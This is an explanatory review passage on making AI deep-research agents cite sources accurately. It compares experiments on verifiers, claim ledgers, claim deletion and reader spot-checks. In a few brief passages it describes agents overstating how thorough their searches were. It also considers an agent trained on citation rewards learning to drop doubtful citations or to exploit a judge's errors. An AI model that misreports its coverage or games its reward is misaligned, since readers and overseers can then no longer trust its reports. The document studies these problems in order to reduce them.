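Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q after analyzing its logs. They had traced most of its citation errors to the orchestrator and had also found many mistakes in the researchers' notes. One change gave the orchestrator the original extracts from the pages each note cited, instead of the note itself. The other added the sentence "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's instructions.

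Each change was tested separately on the 50 English tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much a result would typically vary with a different sample of tasks.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Page extracts instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
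| Added instruction | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Hirsch and colleagues call the gains in recall substantial, but a gain of 5 points is not much more than one standard error, so it could be due to chance. All versions ran on the same tasks, which makes the differences somewhat more reliable than they would seem from the separate standard errors. But the unmodified system's recall was 58.7% on the 20 tasks in the log analysis and 64.5% on these 50, a bigger difference than either change to the system produced. The 6.5-point gain in precision from page extracts is better supported.

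Neither change noticeably reduced report quality. A developer could easily adopt both, though the experiment doesn't show whether their effects would add up.

Models can misreport a text even when they are given the original. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites results from the company Vectara, which tests how faithfully models summarize a supplied document. In October 2026, the latest models of four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet Argon very rarely guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question, so a model's willingness to admit ignorance evidently doesn't predict how faithfully it summarizes.

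Numbers attributed to the wrong source need a different kind of check. In a sample of papers by AI research agents, *Beyond fabrication* found that about four in five unsupported numbers appeared somewhere in the agent's files, but not in the source that should have supported them. A program that only searched the files for each number would miss these errors.

The paper's own checker uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It tests whether the words around a number identify the right result, and compares that match with the matches for nearby numbers. Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, human annotators who hadn't seen its verdicts could trace 78 (92%) to a proper source. But it leaves many good numbers uncertified. An LLM verifier with the same evidence confirmed more of the good numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

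The paper recommends using the rules and the LLM verifier together. For example, a developer could let the rules approve the clear cases and have the LLM verifier flag doubtful ones for a person to check. Whether the rules would work as well on web pages is uncertain, because the numbers in this test came from the agents' own result files.

### Settling the claims before writing the prose

Another approach is to decide what to report before writing. In the "claim-locked" method of *Provenance Before Prose* (2026), the system first enters its findings in a ledger and then writes from it. For the planted roofs, an entry would record that classrooms became cooler, and the system would have to preserve that result when writing.

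Claim-locking was tested on reports about randomized medical trials. People checked whether each report preserved the direction of the trial's result, such as whether a treatment had raised or lowered a measurement. Of 120 claim-locked reports, 116 preserved it, four left it unclear and none reversed it. The other methods reversed the result in between 5.6% and 14.3% of cases.

In a second test, on brain-imaging studies, four reviewers counted faults in report extracts without knowing which method had produced them:

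| Method | Unsupported content (average count) | Overly strong language (average count) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free writing | 1.65 | 2.55 |
| Hybrid | 2.33 | 1.85 |
| Claim-locked | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The hybrid method toned down the language but had more unsupported content than free writing, so partial control over the text isn't necessarily an improvement.

In the trial reports, the system had settled the direction of the result before the claim-locked writing began. The test therefore shows that the ledger preserves a finding during writing, but not that its entries are correct. If an agent wrongly entered the 14% saving with the council's report as its source, the final report would repeat the error.

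A trial result fits easily into a ledger, but a deep research report also compares sources, explains disagreements and draws conclusions. Statements of this kind depend on several entries at once, and neither test covers them.

### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

A developer can also repair an agent's finished text without changing the agent. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of doing this on 916 answers that models had written from retrieved documents. The first could only delete an unsupported claim, the second could also replace it with a sentence from the source, and the third could also rewrite it.

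All three methods reduced hallucinations, but the measured reduction depended heavily on which LLM judged the answers. For the rewriting method, the share of answers with hallucinations fell by 28 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Testing with only one of these judges could therefore have made the method look excellent or nearly useless.

Deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting did under every judge, as expected, since deleting a sentence can't introduce a new error. But deletion also removes good information. One deleted claim combined an unsupported date with the correct length of a prison term. Replacement can produce a sentence that has a source but no longer makes the same point. In another answer, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a source sentence about its menu.

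Deleting every unsupported claim could also remove a lot of true content. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, first checked whether the agent's log supported each claim, then looked for outside evidence on the claims that needed it. Between 43% and 91% of the claims without support in the log turned out to be true. An agent would do better to search for a source before deleting such claims. If the search fails, the agent could keep the claim and tell the reader that it found no source.

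Mistakes by the checker add to the cost. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 cases in which an automatic verifier had rejected a claim about heart treatment:

| Finding of the audit | Cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
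| The claim followed a different version of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

The 606 cases came from only 160 distinct claims. Still, automatic deletion would have removed nearly as many claims that the verifier had misjudged as claims that were really contradicted. In medicine, deleting a correct warning may do as much harm as leaving in a false one.

### Checking findings before the agent builds on them

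A verifying agent can catch errors during the research instead of afterwards. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how old the US president's wife was when the Camp David Accords were signed. If the research agent wrongly decides that the president was Ronald Reagan, it can look up Nancy Reagan's birth date and calculate her age correctly, and still give a wrong answer.

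PANINI-DR first breaks the question into smaller ones and records which of them depend on others. A researcher agent proposes an answer to each, with its evidence. A separate verifier then decides whether the evidence supports the answer and rules out plausible alternatives. If the question is which president signed a document, for example, the verifier would reject Reagan if he wasn't in office on the date of signing. The researcher receives the objection and can try again, up to five times per assignment. Accepted answers go into a shared record that other agents can use.

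Adding a verifier and citation checks raised the system's accuracy by 16 points on 150 difficult questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The share of questions with a correct answer that could also be recovered from the saved evidence rose by the same amount, so the gain didn't come from lucky guesses or memory.

The verifier accepted 101 proposals after rejecting an earlier attempt and giving feedback. In 77 of these, the researcher had changed the answer or its sources. In the other 24, it had changed neither. It may have pointed to a better passage, or the verifier may have been inconsistent.

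With all this checking, PANINI-DR used an estimated 7.3 times as much computation as SLEUTH, the next-best system. Turali and colleagues also ran SLEUTH eight times per question and took its most common answer, which used slightly more computation than PANINI-DR. SLEUTH's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 64.7%, compared with PANINI-DR's 73.3%, so extra computation alone could close nearly half the gap. Allowing more verification didn't consistently improve the answers.

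According to Turali and colleagues, the DeepVerifier system uses a rubric to criticize an answer and prompts further attempts, while Marco DeepResearch checks candidate answers to decide what to research next. They describe the improvements from such feedback as substantial.

Better answers to short questions don't necessarily mean fewer unsupported claims in long reports. PANINI-DR's tests used one language model and fixed collections of documents, and most of the questions had a single short answer or a list of items. A report may contain hundreds of claims, many too vague to verify this way. An experiment on reports would have to measure citation precision and recall with the verifier on and off.

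### Admitting gaps in the research

Improving an agent's search can reduce misleading statements about that search. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, using subagents made more reviews complete, so fewer misled the reader. Telling the agent to disclose obstacles can also help, as OpenAI found with its coding agent.

The evidence on training is less encouraging. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks did not stop its later models from producing misleading reviews. No one seems to have tested how the penalty for wrong answers proposed by Kalai and colleagues would affect reports with citations.

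Rewarding an agent for supported citations could also backfire. If the reward depended only on citation precision, the agent could score higher by leaving doubtful claims uncited. If it depended on an LLM judge, the agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. GPT-Researcher, for instance, often accepted a claim because it had found pages on the right topic. An agent trained with that checker could be rewarded without finding a page that contained the fact. A safer reward would combine citation precision and recall, and developers would need to have people or a different judge check the results.

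The most direct remedy for coverage claims would be to attach the search log to the report. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) used a design that could test this, although it concerns agents that carry out scientific analyses. The researchers took 50 claims from each agent's report and altered some of them. An AI auditor then labelled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, using either the report alone or the report and the research records. Because the reports, alterations and auditor stayed the same, any difference in how well the auditor detected the alterations would show how much the records helped.

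A researcher could adapt this to web research by changing "four searches" to "a comprehensive review" in some reports, then asking readers to find the false statements with and without the log. No one seems to have run such an experiment on deep research reports, or to have tested the simpler option of having a conventional program count the searches, opened pages and failed requests and write the coverage statement. This would prevent exaggerated numbers, though the program couldn't judge whether the search was adequate.

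### Checking a sample of claims

Until such remedies are common, readers have to do some checking themselves. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) argue that the main work in using a report is tracing each claim to the passage that supports it, rather than reading the report. They propose measuring this "audit effort" alongside source quality.

Checking a random sample takes less time but leaves considerable uncertainty. Suppose a reader picks 30 claims at random from a long report, checks each against its source, and finds no errors. If 9.5% of the report's claims were bad, a sample of 30 would still look perfect 5% of the time. The reader can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 9.5%. For a sample of *n* claims with no errors, the limit is:

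highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Claims checked, all correct | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These limits assume a very long report. If the report has only 100 claims and a sample of 30 has no bad ones, up to 8 of the 100 could plausibly still be bad. If three of the 30 claims fail, the best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 27%.

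The calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes every bad claim. If the reader catches only 60% of them, the true error rate could be about 16% even when the reader finds no errors in a sample of 30. This is a realistic concern, since the unaided experts in the study by Huang and colleagues labelled only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. Checking a sample of cited claims also cannot reveal studies that the agent never found.

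The time needed to check a claim varies widely. Annotators who examined research logs for Zhan and colleagues spent 10 to 20 seconds on each claim or action, which came to 25 to 50 hours for 20 logs. Those who checked sentences against an agent's inputs for Hirsch and colleagues needed about 10 minutes per sentence. At these rates, checking 30 claims would take between 5 minutes and 5 hours. Quoting the supporting passage beside each claim would probably make checking much faster, because the reader wouldn't have to search the page for it.

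An automatic checker is another option. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so checking 30 claims would cost about $35. But with an accuracy of 83%, it would misjudge about five of them.

Readers can also ask for better evidence when they request a report. Zhu and colleagues wrote a general instruction that tells the agent to treat what it finds as unverified until another source corroborates it, to use primary sources for its main conclusions, and to qualify or omit weakly supported claims. Adding such an instruction is easy, but the small gains from a similar one in AI-Q suggest that it won't replace checking.

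Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much work the agent saved. If a report replaces two days of research, a reader can spend five hours checking 30 claims and still save most of the time. If the research would have taken only four hours, that check takes longer than the research itself, so it is better to check the few claims that matter most than a random sample. Someone deciding whether to pay for a planted roof, for example, would start with the claim of a 14% saving.
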